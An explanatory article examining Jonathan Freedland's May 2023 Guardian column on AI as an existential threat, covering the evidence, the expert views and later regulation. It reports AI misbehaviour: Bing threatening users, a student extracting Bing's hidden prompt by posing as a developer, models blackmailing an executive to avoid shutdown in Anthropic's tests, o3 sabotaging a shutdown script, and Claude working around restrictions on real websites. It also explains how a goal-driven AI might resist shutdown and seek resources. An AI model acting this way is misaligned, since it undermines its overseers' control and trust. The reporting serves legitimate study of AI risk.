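# Jonathan Freedland's 2023 Guardian writing on AI as a threat to humanity

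## Who is Jonathan Freedland, and what else has he said about AI?

Jonathan Freedland is a British journalist who writes a weekly Guardian column, mainly about politics in Britain, the United States and the Middle East. His column of 26 May 2023, *The future of AI is chilling*, was about artificial intelligence. It starts with his unease at what some chatbots had told their users. Chatbots are programs that converse in text, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or the one Microsoft added to its Bing search engine. They run on models that have learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The article also argues that a later and much more powerful kind of AI could kill everyone, and it ends by calling for governments to restrain the companies that build chatbots.

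Researchers call a danger on that scale an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The worry mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Freedland added that such a system would form goals of its own, and much of his argument depends on this claim. Philosophers and computer scientists had discussed the idea for decades before Freedland and other writers brought it to the opinion pages of general newspapers in the first half of 2023.

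In the column, which the AI newsletter Ben's Bites carries in full, Freedland counts himself among "lay folk". He bases his case on other people's fear, writing that "those who know it best fear it most."

### Career

Freedland began his career at the short-lived Sunday Correspondent, joined the BBC as a news reporter in 1990 and went to Washington for the Guardian in 1993. According to the Orwell Foundation's short biography, *Jonathan Freedland*, he has been a Guardian columnist since 1997. He also ran the paper's opinion section as executive editor from May 2014 to early 2016. He won a special Orwell Prize for his journalism in 2014.

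Outside the paper, he presents The Long View, a BBC Radio 4 series that compares current events with episodes from the past. He has hosted Politics Weekly America, the Guardian's podcast on US politics. Since 2021, he and the Israeli news anchor Yonit Levi have presented the podcast Unholy: Two Jews on the News. He also writes thrillers, nearly all under the name Sam Bourne. His book *The Escape Artist* (2022) reached number two on the Sunday Times bestseller list. It is a biography of Rudolf Vrba, who escaped from Auschwitz and tried to warn the world about it.

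Freedland is a political journalist, and none of this is technical work. He offers readers his judgement about whom to believe on whether AGI is near and whether it would be dangerous, so it is worth knowing what the people he believed had said by the time he wrote.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.
- 7 February 2023: Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, and within days users were posting menacing replies of the kind that later set Freedland writing.
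- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the pause letter, which asked for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems.
- 28 April 2023: The Economist published an essay on AI by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, from which Freedland would quote.
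- 1 May 2023: News broke that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had resigned from Google, as New Statesman (2023) put it, "in order to warn of the risks".
- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his own industry.
- 22 May 2023: A fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on social media.
- 24 May 2023: Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss the risks of AI.
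- 26 May 2023: The Guardian published Freedland's column.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its extinction statement.

The extinction statement is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for work on neural networks. Other signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and several hundred academics, engineers and executives.

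Freedland's column appeared four days before the statement, so he was not responding to it, though the wording of his alarm is very close. The text supports that date. Freedland places Hinton's resignation "earlier this month" and the Pentagon fake "on Monday", and a notice at the foot of the column advertises a Guardian event on 1 June. The shortened version in the Guardian Weekly dated 2 June may cause confusion because it did appear after the statement. That version is headlined *The chilling battle with AI* and opens with the Bing transcript, omitting the original first line, "It started with an ick."

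Freedland deserves a little more credit for writing before the Center for AI Safety published its statement. He could not yet cite the heads of the three best-known AI companies jointly ranking the risk of extinction alongside nuclear war, which would have been the best single piece of support for his claim that insiders were frightened. He had to rely on individuals and the pause letter instead. But he was hardly early, since Hinton had been giving interviews for nearly four weeks and the prime minister had already held his meeting. Freedland's article and the Center's statement both drew on that spring's warnings, and Hinton features in both.

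### Before 2023: fakes, bots and lies

Freedland had worried for years about people using technology to lie. His clearest early treatment of the subject is the novel *To Kill the Truth*, which he published under the pen name Sam Bourne in February 2019.

In the novel, conspirators try to destroy the evidence of history's worst crimes by murdering historians and Holocaust survivors and burning libraries. *Sam Bourne*, The Arts Desk's review of the book, describes a computer attack that disables security at the world's great libraries and takes over their electrical systems, so that eleven of a group of twelve burn down. The attackers also wipe the digital back-ups and target the heroine, a former White House aide named Maggie Costello, with fake emails and fake sex tapes. The reviewer sees in the story a "not-so-subtle plea" against trusting technology as much as people do.

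Rather little of this plot is about AI. Murphy, in *Facts first casualty in the truth wars*, names artificial intelligence as one ingredient of the story and mentions that the villains replicate Costello's voice for conversations she never had. That is a real use of AI, and it was fairly new in 2019. But the villains are human, and they believe that people fight wars out of revenge and would stop if they had no past to avenge. Their machines follow instructions, and nobody in Murphy's or The Arts Desk's account of the plot faces software that pursues its own goals.

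In an interview that spring, *Novel envisions Yad Vashem burning as plotters eradicate historical truth*, Freedland told Philpot that "much of technology really frightens me". His example was a recording that scientists synthesised in 2018 of John F. Kennedy giving the speech he was on his way to deliver in Dallas when he was shot. The makers presented it as a breakthrough, but Freedland immediately thought that the same technique could produce a speech Kennedy never meant to give, or a recording of Barack Obama "confessing" that he was born in Kenya. As a novelist, he was most interested in the possibility of burying true evidence under false evidence, which he thought readers would find newer than the idea of burning it.

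Ora Et Labora's *Sam Bourne aka Jonathan Freedland*, an undated podcast episode about the novel, has a similar pitch. According to its blurb, "galloping technology" is responsible for fake archive footage and bogus recordings of historical figures, and governments spread fake news.

The fear began outside technology, in 2000, when Freedland reported on the libel case that the Holocaust denier David Irving brought against the historian Deborah Lipstadt. Day after day he watched Irving dismiss documents, eyewitnesses and perpetrators' confessions, and he told Philpot that it had felt like the ground falling away beneath his feet. The feeling returned in 2016 with the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election campaign. Synthetic audio seems to have alarmed him because it would give future deniers like Irving a better tool.

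Freedland also told Philpot that his thrillers take an anxiety, "usually an anxiety I myself have", and push it to its most extreme form so that people see the problem more clearly. This is a good way to write a thriller but a less reliable way to estimate a risk, because the extreme form of a problem may be far less likely than the ordinary one. Freedland did not say that he writes columns this way, and the column relies on named experts. Still, he had long practised following a technology to its worst conclusion before he wrote about AI.

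Freedland's most direct statement about AI before 2023 is in an essay on three books about disinformation, published in the 20 August 2020 issue of The New York Review of Books. The books were *Active Measures* by Thomas Rid, *The Hacker and the State* by Ben Buchanan and *Lie Machines* by Philip Howard. Much of the essay is about Russian interference in the 2016 US election, but it discusses automated accounts, or bots, throughout. Drawing on the books, Freedland wrote that a former Mexican president had 75,000 bots applauding him online, that bots conducted almost half of all Russian conversation on Twitter, and that young activists for Britain's Labour Party had built a bot to talk about left-wing politics with strangers on Tinder.

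Freedland asked whether modern disinformation differs in degree or in kind from that of the Cold War. He granted the case for calm, since Rid traces a century of forgeries and front organisations that democracies survived. But he judged the difference to be one of kind. A KGB forger in the 1950s, he argued, might reach a few thousand readers with one pamphlet, whereas his successors can send millions of people a message fitted to each of them. Data from purchases and internet-connected household devices reveals where each person is susceptible. The work has also become cheap, so it no longer takes a government to do it.

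He then wrote that fake audio and video already existed and that fake fact-checking sites would probably follow. "Chatbots are in their infancy, but they are growing more sophisticated," he added. He imagined Twitter feeds full of AI bots, and WhatsApp messages from "digital personalities" designed to look and sound like people the recipient knows. This was two years and three months before ChatGPT. His forecast of what cheap generative AI would be good for was sound, and it didn't rely on the idea of machines having purposes.

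His remedies in 2020 fitted that diagnosis. He relayed Howard's proposals for breaking a few technology companies' hold over personal data, including a rule that platforms give a tenth of their advertising space to public service announcements. He also wanted American elections to leave a paper record. But he thought Russian operations had worked because Americans were already bitterly divided, so the best defence was for voters to call a truce in the culture war. That remedy makes sense if the threat is other people using machines, but it would do nothing about an AI that pursued its own aims.

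In the column, Freedland repeats the essay's warning that AI could erode what people take to be true, now using the Pentagon photograph as his example. His demand that every bot identify itself as a bot responds almost exactly to the essay's worry about "digital personalities". He again considers a reassuring historical comparison, this time that people always panic at new technology, and again decides that it does not reassure him. The column also raises a possibility he had not written about in 2019 or 2020, that AI might act against people of its own accord.

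There is only weak evidence that the change came from Harari's interviews on Unholy, though he had been a guest twice before the column appeared. The billing for the first interview, *A conversation with Yuval Noah Harari*, lists topics including pandemics, climate change, corporations and governments, and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, but does not mention AI. The second interview, on 31 March 2023, came nine days after the pause letter. Unholy's producers introduced Harari as a man "usually preoccupied with the climate emergency and the rise of AI", but they did so to explain that he would instead discuss the protests in Israel against the government's overhaul of the courts, and his fear of a dictatorship there. The influence Freedland himself acknowledges is Harari's essay in the Economist.

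Web and news searches for Freedland's name found no other comment by him on AI from before May 2023, and no earlier column playing down the danger. The searches did not cover his other novels or Politics Weekly America.

### After May 2023

The same kind of search for June 2023 to December 2026, again excluding the podcast, finds no further article by Freedland about AI.

The nearest thing to a return to the subject is on the podcast Unholy, which ran an interview in mid-June 2026 with Nir Bar Dea, chief executive of the hedge fund Bridgewater. He spoke of a changing world order colliding with an AI-driven technological revolution. According to the running order Unholy Media published, the part on AI lasts a little over two of the 42 minutes and covers the race to build infrastructure and Israel's lag in it. The episode's description includes Bar Dea's views but not Freedland's. On 4 June,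 Freedland and Levi presented an episode with a segment of about three minutes on what smartphones have done to society. The month's other programmes covered Iran, Benjamin Netanyahu, American politics and the aftermath of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

His books since the column have also been on other subjects. He has published a children's story based on an unpublished tale by the German Jewish writer Ulrich Alexander Boschwitz, and *The Traitors Circle* (2025), a history of a resistance network in Nazi Germany.

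So there is no basis for saying that his view of AI hardened or softened after 2023. His apparent silence is also weak evidence that he lost interest or changed his mind, because he regularly writes about American politics and the Middle East, and both produced a lot of news between 2023 and 2026.

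## Why did the column say AI could threaten humanity, and does the argument hold?

Freedland's argument starts from his revulsion at Bing's replies. He concedes that revulsion is a poor basis for judgement and tries to think about the good AI might do, but he remains afraid because experts are afraid too. He writes that they fear AGI that sets its own goals, and he describes three ways this could end badly: people could use AI to kill, AI could destroy the shared sense of what is true, or an AI could remove humans because they were in its way. Only the last explains why a machine might kill everyone, and he gives it a single paragraph.

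### The Bing conversations

Freedland recalls "a transcript posted by a tech writer" in which Bing told the user "I am your master" and "later" added that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's. Bing actually gave those two replies to different people.

Bing gave the "master" reply during an argument about the time of day. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel quoted it more fully in *I am Bing, and I am evil*, a February 2023 essay in The Intrinsic Perspective. Freedland's ellipsis replaces a sentence in which Bing orders the user to agree that the time is 11:56:32 GMT. With that sentence included, the reply is comic as well as menacing. Freedland presents "I am Bing and I know everything" as a separate declaration, but it comes from the start of the same reply.

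Bing wrote the line about survival to Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old engineering student in Germany. He had earlier posed as an OpenAI developer to get Bing to reveal its hidden instructions, then posted them on Twitter. When he later asked Bing for its opinion of him, it searched the web, found what he had done and called him a threat. Tangermann reports in *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* that von Hagen then asked whether his survival mattered more than the chatbot's. His question had therefore already set up the choice between human and machine. In a similar exchange collected by the programmer Simon Willison, von Hagen asked Bing to rank protecting its rules against not harming him.

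"I am. I am not" comes from another case. In *‘I want to be human.’*, published by Digital Trends, technology reporter Jacob Roach describes trying to check a similar screenshot from Reddit and having an unnerving conversation of his own, in which Bing generated pleas for him not to have it taken offline. Neither of Freedland's opening quotations is in Roach's account. Freedland may have read one of the round-ups circulating that month and remembered it as a single conversation.

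The replies were probably genuine. Hoel warned that he could not verify the screenshots, most of which came from Reddit, but von Hagen posted a video of his exchange, and Willison thought the Reddit examples were too consistent with the others to be fake. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023) reported that Microsoft had admitted Bing could go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions.

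The transcripts are still poor evidence that Bing wanted anything. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, explained one apparent breakdown as a language model predicting the next words after absorbing too much bad science fiction. Freedland partly makes this point when he says the bot sounded as if it had been raised on B-movies. People who worried about extinction read the transcripts the same way. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk on his blog Cold Takes, guessed that Bing was acting out a familiar kind of story, but added that this could be dangerous too. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #1*, an anxious survey of the episode, warned against taking a text predictor's answers about its feelings seriously.

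The same material supports a better argument, that companies are releasing AI products before they understand them. Microsoft, apparently in a hurry to beat Google, released a product whose behaviour it could not predict, and then had to limit conversations to a handful of messages. Karnofsky drew this lesson. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, told Time that Bing was "a warning shot". Freedland discusses the companies only at the end of his article, when he proposes rules for them, and he never connects them to the transcripts that upset him.

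### Second thoughts

In one of the column's more careful passages, Freedland doubts his own reaction. He notes that moral philosophers try to set aside "the yuck factor" and hopes he is only having the kind of spasm that earlier technologies provoked. Not all philosophers set it aside; Leon Kass argued in a 1997 essay against human cloning that repugnance can express a wisdom people cannot put into words. But Freedland takes the stricter view, so he has to give reasons in the rest of the column.

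The shortened version of Freedland's column in the Guardian Weekly leaves out most of this. It omits the yuck factor, his admission that it is probably wrong to be wary of AI just because it is spooky, the "I am. I am not" reply, and a haiku about world domination by ChatGPT. The only self-criticism left is one sentence saying that new technologies often alarm people at first, so the article moves from menacing quotations to frightened experts with much less doubt in between.

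Freedland balances the fear with an antibiotic that scientists had discovered "all thanks to AI". Researchers at McMaster University and MIT announced the drug, abaucin, on 25 May 2023. They had tested about 7,500 chemicals against the bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii*, trained a model on the results and used it to rank 6,680 more. They then tested 240 of those in the laboratory and found nine promising candidates. Abaucin controlled an infection in mice, but no patient had been treated with it. AI did speed up the search, but "all thanks to" leaves out a lot of laboratory work. The example also doesn't count against the danger Freedland has in mind, because a program that ranks molecules is far from AGI and a halt to training models larger than GPT-4 would not have affected it.

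He is less careful about the harms AI was already doing. He calls BT's plan to shed up to 55,000 jobs "surely a harbinger", but the company attributed only about 10,000 of the cuts to AI and automation, and many of the others to finishing its fibre network. The Weekly dropped this example. Both versions include OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 finished in the top 10% on the US bar exam. In a re-analysis published in 2024, Eric Martínez showed that the comparison used a February sitting in which many candidates had failed before. He put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates, and about the 42nd on the essays. Freedland could hardly have known that in 2023, and GPT-4 would have passed either way.

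### Hinton and the pause letter

Freedland relies most on Hinton, and reports him fairly on the main point. Fortune (2023) reported on 2 May that Hinton had told the BBC chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but soon might be. He compared them to English-speaking aliens in more than one interview, and did so again in The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023). There he also said he had been unable to sleep for months and guessed that AI would overtake people in perhaps 5 to 20 years.

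Hinton's regret was milder than Freedland suggests. The New York Times had reported that a part of Hinton regretted his life's work, and Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* repeated the phrase. Two days later, Hinton told a conference that the reporter had pressed him and that he had admitted to slight regrets at most. He thought his research had been reasonable when he did it.

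More seriously, the column omits why Hinton changed his mind. He had long assumed that making artificial networks more like the brain would make them better. By 2023 he suspected that they already learned better than the brain does. He pointed out that a large language model had at most about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's hundred trillion, yet knew far more than any one person. Copies of a model can also share what they learn by exchanging the numbers that encode it, whereas people have to explain things to each other slowly. Because Freedland gives only the conclusion and the alarm, readers can't examine this argument and have to take Hinton's word for it.

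Hinton was still warning in 2025 that AI could take control, as Nolan reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Later that year he told TMTPost, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that the safest course might be to build systems that care for people as a mother cares for a baby, an idea he had held for only a few months.

The column's clearest error is about who signed the pause letter. Freedland writes that the signatories included "Elon Musk and the people behind ChatGPT". Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, did sign, but he had left its board in 2018, nearly five years before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's leaders did not sign. Altman's name appeared on an early list without his consent, and the organisers removed it. In April he said that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. He did sign the extinction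 statement, but only after the column was published.

"More than 1,000 big players" also overstates how prominent the signatories were. Anyone could sign the letter online, and it had over 27,000 signatures by early May, according to Brown, who reported on a talk by Hinton for MIT's Sloan School of Management. The signatories did include eminent researchers such as Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Not all of the signatories were "scared of" AGI, although Freedland goes on to say they were. The letter included questions about machines flooding people with propaganda and automating away their jobs, as well as replacing humanity. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked signatories that spring why they had signed. Many gave reasons other than the risk of extinction, including the speed of commercial competition.

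### Do those who know AI best fear it most?

Some prominent AI researchers did not share this alarm. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. He and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, broadcast a discussion against the proposed pause on 7 April 2023, seven weeks before the column. In June LeCun told the BBC that fears of AI taking over were "preposterously ridiculous", and he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark in a public debate on existential risk. He argued mainly that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Humans have that wish because they evolved as social animals, he said, and engineers need not build it into a machine. Of the three prize-winners, Freedland mentions only Hinton, who was alarmed, as was Bengio.

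Surveys are a less selective guide to researchers' views. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied, or 17% of those contacted. It asked some of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from human inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. If these were careful estimates, the second figure should not be higher, because the second question covers only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome.

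Katja Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in the autumn of 2023 with 2,778 researchers, and the two medians were the same. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good results from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Many respondents were hopeful but also saw a serious chance of catastrophe.

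Survey evidence about AI in general goes against Freedland's claim that experts "fear it most". The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States in 2024 and found that 15% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. The pattern may reverse for extinction. In a forecasting tournament whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2023, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Forecasters with a strong record on short-range questions put it at 0.38%, and months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

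This kind of testimony can show that many well-informed people take extinction by AI seriously as a possibility, which is enough to answer anyone who dismisses it as science fiction. It can't show how likely extinction is, because skill at building neural networks doesn't necessarily bring skill at predicting what societies will do with them, and nobody has a track record on events that have never happened. Freedland needed only the modest claim that many experts are afraid, which would have summarized the evidence more accurately than the better-written line he used.

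### Three routes to harm

Freedland calls the arrival of AGI a "category leap". But greater ability does not guarantee independence, and a very capable system might do only what people ask of it. His first two dangers do not depend on AGI.

For the first he quotes Hinton saying that Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to build "hyper-intelligent robots with the goal of killing Ukrainians". The quotation is accurate, and in the report that Fortune (2023) carried on 4 May, it illustrates what malicious people or governments might do with AI, including swaying elections and waging war. The goal in this example is Putin's, and the robots, though terrible, would be a weapon under his control.

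The second danger is the erosion of truth. Freedland writes that the US stock market "plunged" after the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon went viral. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% in response to the crude fake, and a prompt denial from officials was still enough to reverse the drop within minutes.

He then quotes Harari's warning that people may wage entire wars "because of their belief in this or that illusion", and applies it to fears created by machines. In the Economist essay, that sentence summarises the teaching of Hindu and Buddhist sages that people live among illusions of their own making. Harari did go on to argue that AI could trap humanity behind a new curtain of illusions, and that it could make people pull the trigger by telling them the right story, so Freedland's conclusion is roughly right, but he quotes the wrong sentence to support it. Freedland also cuts short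 Harari's phrase about "a new weapon of mass destruction", which makes it sound like a bomb. Harari described a weapon that can annihilate "our mental and social world", and was writing about the ruin of culture and democracy through language.

For the third danger, Freedland turns to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a too-powerful AI to kill every human being and all other biological life. Freedland quotes him accurately from a Time article of 29 March 2023 and keeps the important qualifier "under present conditions". But describing Yudkowsky as an "AI pioneer" may mislead. In 2000 he founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he did much to create the study of how advanced AI might go wrong, but he did not build the systems that made Hinton famous. He was also far more certain than most of the researchers in the surveys, and had refused to sign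 the pause letter because he thought its demands were too weak.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has also been wrong before. The Guardian's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later book he co-wrote, recalls that he once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. That is fair, but the failed prediction is a reason to examine his argument and not rely on his verdict alone.

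Part of that argument is about how a computer program could hurt anyone. In Yudkowsky's biological example, an AI with no body could use commercial laboratories to make things for it in the physical world. Freedland thinks this would "surely not pose too steep a challenge". Ordering laboratory work is easy, but turning it into a threat to the whole species would take many further steps, which people could notice or interrupt. An AI far more capable than any human scientist might still manage it, and Freedland assumes such an AI when he writes "surely".

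### From having a goal to harming people

Freedland asks readers to imagine an AI with a goal that humans obstruct just by existing, but he doesn't explain why a goal would turn people into obstacles. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro set out a version of it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

An AI system might choose its actions by how well they serve some final goal, such as proving theorems. It will prove more theorems if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. It will also do better with more computers and electricity, and worse if someone rewrites its goal. Staying on, gathering resources and protecting the goal are useful for almost any purpose, so a system could pursue them without hatred or a survival instinct. People might switch it off or want the electricity for something else.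 If the goal gives no weight to human welfare, and the system is powerful enough to win a conflict, removing people could be its best plan. In the talk that Brown reported, Hinton argued more briefly that a system able to set its own sub-goals would soon find that gaining control helps with all the others.

This partly answers LeCun's objection, because the desire for control comes from the task and nobody has to build it in. But each step can fail. Developers might train systems that put human instructions ahead of any long-term goal, or that pursue small tasks and then stop. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the reasoning. He found that agents with randomly chosen desires would lean towards preserving those desires and keeping their options open, but he found no general lean towards acquiring resources. He judged that this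 only weakly supports Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe.

Few people in the field seem to have considered the argument. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI professionals for a January 2025 paper, and only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Those least worried about catastrophe tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This gives Freedland's maxim some support, if "know it best" means knowing the arguments about risk. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about those arguments.

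### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In May 2023 the argument was almost entirely theoretical. Researchers have since tested models that can carry out long tasks with software tools, and some of these models have acted against instructions that got in the way of completing a task.

Anthropic published the best-known experiment in June 2025. It placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm and gave them access to its email. In one scenario, emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Explicit instructions against such conduct made blackmail less frequent but did not eliminate it. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary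 use.

Claude blackmailed the executive far more often in runs where it had said the situation was real than in runs where it had said the situation was a test. This counts against the idea that Claude was playing a part in a story, which was the old explanation of Bing.

Experiments on shutdown are harder to interpret. Palisade Research, a non-profit, told OpenAI's o3 model to solve maths problems and to allow itself to be shut down. The model still sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then examined similar behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that it stopped when they stated clearly that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. They concluded that the model had been confused about which instruction mattered more, and that a desire to survive wasn't needed to explain its behaviour.

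By 2026, AI models had acted in unintended ways outside staged experiments. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had done so on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune reported that month that one model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police, who treated it as spam. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

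These incidents are relevant to the step Freedland skipped. They show that a system working on a task people assigned can treat a human rule as something to get around, without having a goal of its own. His "category leap" therefore looks less necessary to the danger than he thought. The incidents give much less support to the idea that an AI would kill to finish its work or could defeat people trying to stop it.

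## What did the column ask governments to do, and what has been done since?

Freedland warns readers against "a bleak fatalism". He argues that people have restrained dangerous technologies before and that governments could do the same with AI. By December 2026, some governments had adopted two of his proposals, transparency from AI companies and a requirement that bots reveal they are not human. They had also partly adopted his proposal on training data. No government had paused AI development or capped the computing power that companies may use to train a model. Lawmakers were working on several of these ideas before he wrote, and there is no sign that his column influenced them.

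### Cloning, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons

Freedland writes that ethics laws stopped work on human replication "in its tracks". After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many governments banned reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. Britain passed its ban in 2001, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005. The United States never passed a federal ban, yet nobody there or elsewhere has produced a verified human clone. Research on cloned embryos continued, and in May 2013 a team in Oregon reported extracting stem cells from some. The ban on cloned babies was also easy to keep because animal cloning usually fails, few people wanted a cloned child, and no large industry stood to lose money.

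The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let countries keep stockpiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans making and storing them, and requires members to declare what they have and admit inspectors. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stocks on 7 July 2023, six weeks after the column appeared. But Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013, and in 2018 attackers used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Freedland says the world controls these weapons "however imperfectly", a fair qualification that the shortened version in the Guardian Weekly leaves out. He is wrong to call them an existential risk, because they can kill thousands of people in one place but there is no plausible way to spread them over everyone on Earth.

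Freedland thinks nuclear weapons are the best comparison, and quotes Harari's claim that people "reshaped the entire international order" to control them. That took decades. The United States proposed international control in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections of their nuclear material. Nine countries have the bomb today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. But the treaty did not stop countries that already had the bomb from building more. The world's arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s before falling to roughly 12,000, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

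AI would be harder to restrain than any of these. Governments built and owned the bombs, but private companies own the leading AI models and make money by selling access to them. Investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion, according to the research group Epoch AI, so a strict limit would have rich opponents. An October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months.

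AI models are also much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, but a finished AI model is a file. Some developers publish theirs, and Epoch AI found that these open-weight models were only six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A limit that applied only to the leading companies might therefore delay the danger by less than a year.

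The nuclear comparison works best for finding facilities. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and inspectors could find those buildings much as they find enrichment plants. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI also estimated that the best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, so inspectors would have many other places to watch.

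### Making bots reveal themselves

Freedland calls transparency the simplest of his proposals and wants a rule that a bot "cannot pretend to be human". Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Sidley lists exceptions for cases where this is already obvious and for some systems that the law authorises to detect crime.

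The same part of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, sound and images. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, points out that the extra time did not extend to the requirement that chatbots identify themselves. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) describes guidelines under which organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it.

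The idea was several years old when Freedland proposed it. Since July 2019, California has banned people from using an undisclosed bot to mislead someone into buying something or to influence their vote. The European Commission included a chatbot rule in its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. California went further in 2025 with a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to give a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human. The United States has no such general federal rule.

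Such a duty helps against deception by companies that obey the law. But a fraudster running an open-weight model on a private computer can ignore it, and Freedland had worried about that sort of person in 2020. The duty also does little to prevent extinction. Bing never hid that it was a chatbot, so the duty would not have changed the transcripts that frightened him.

### Transparency from companies

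Freedland does not say what companies should disclose. EU law requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The risks include loss of control and help with biological or nuclear weapons, so the law covers much of what Freedland feared.

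Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn. The Commission says it will try "technical compliance dialogues" with companies before using these powers. Some doubt that the office could use them often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

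In the United States, most regulation has come from the states. President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government in October 2023, but Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. California then passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

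After Congress declined to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Trump tried to get the same result through an executive order in December 2025, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a hostile account of his policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one.

Even with these laws, outsiders know rather little about the companies. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI labs. It published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents and how it divides its computing power. These figures are useful, but Anthropic chose what to measure. It also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems.

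### Limits on training data

Freedland suggests limiting how much data companies can feed to AI. Models generally improve when they learn from more text, so a cap could slow progress. No government has set one. Less than a year after the column, Meta had trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Companies can also train models on text that other models have generated, and a regulator would have to decide whether that text counts toward the cap.

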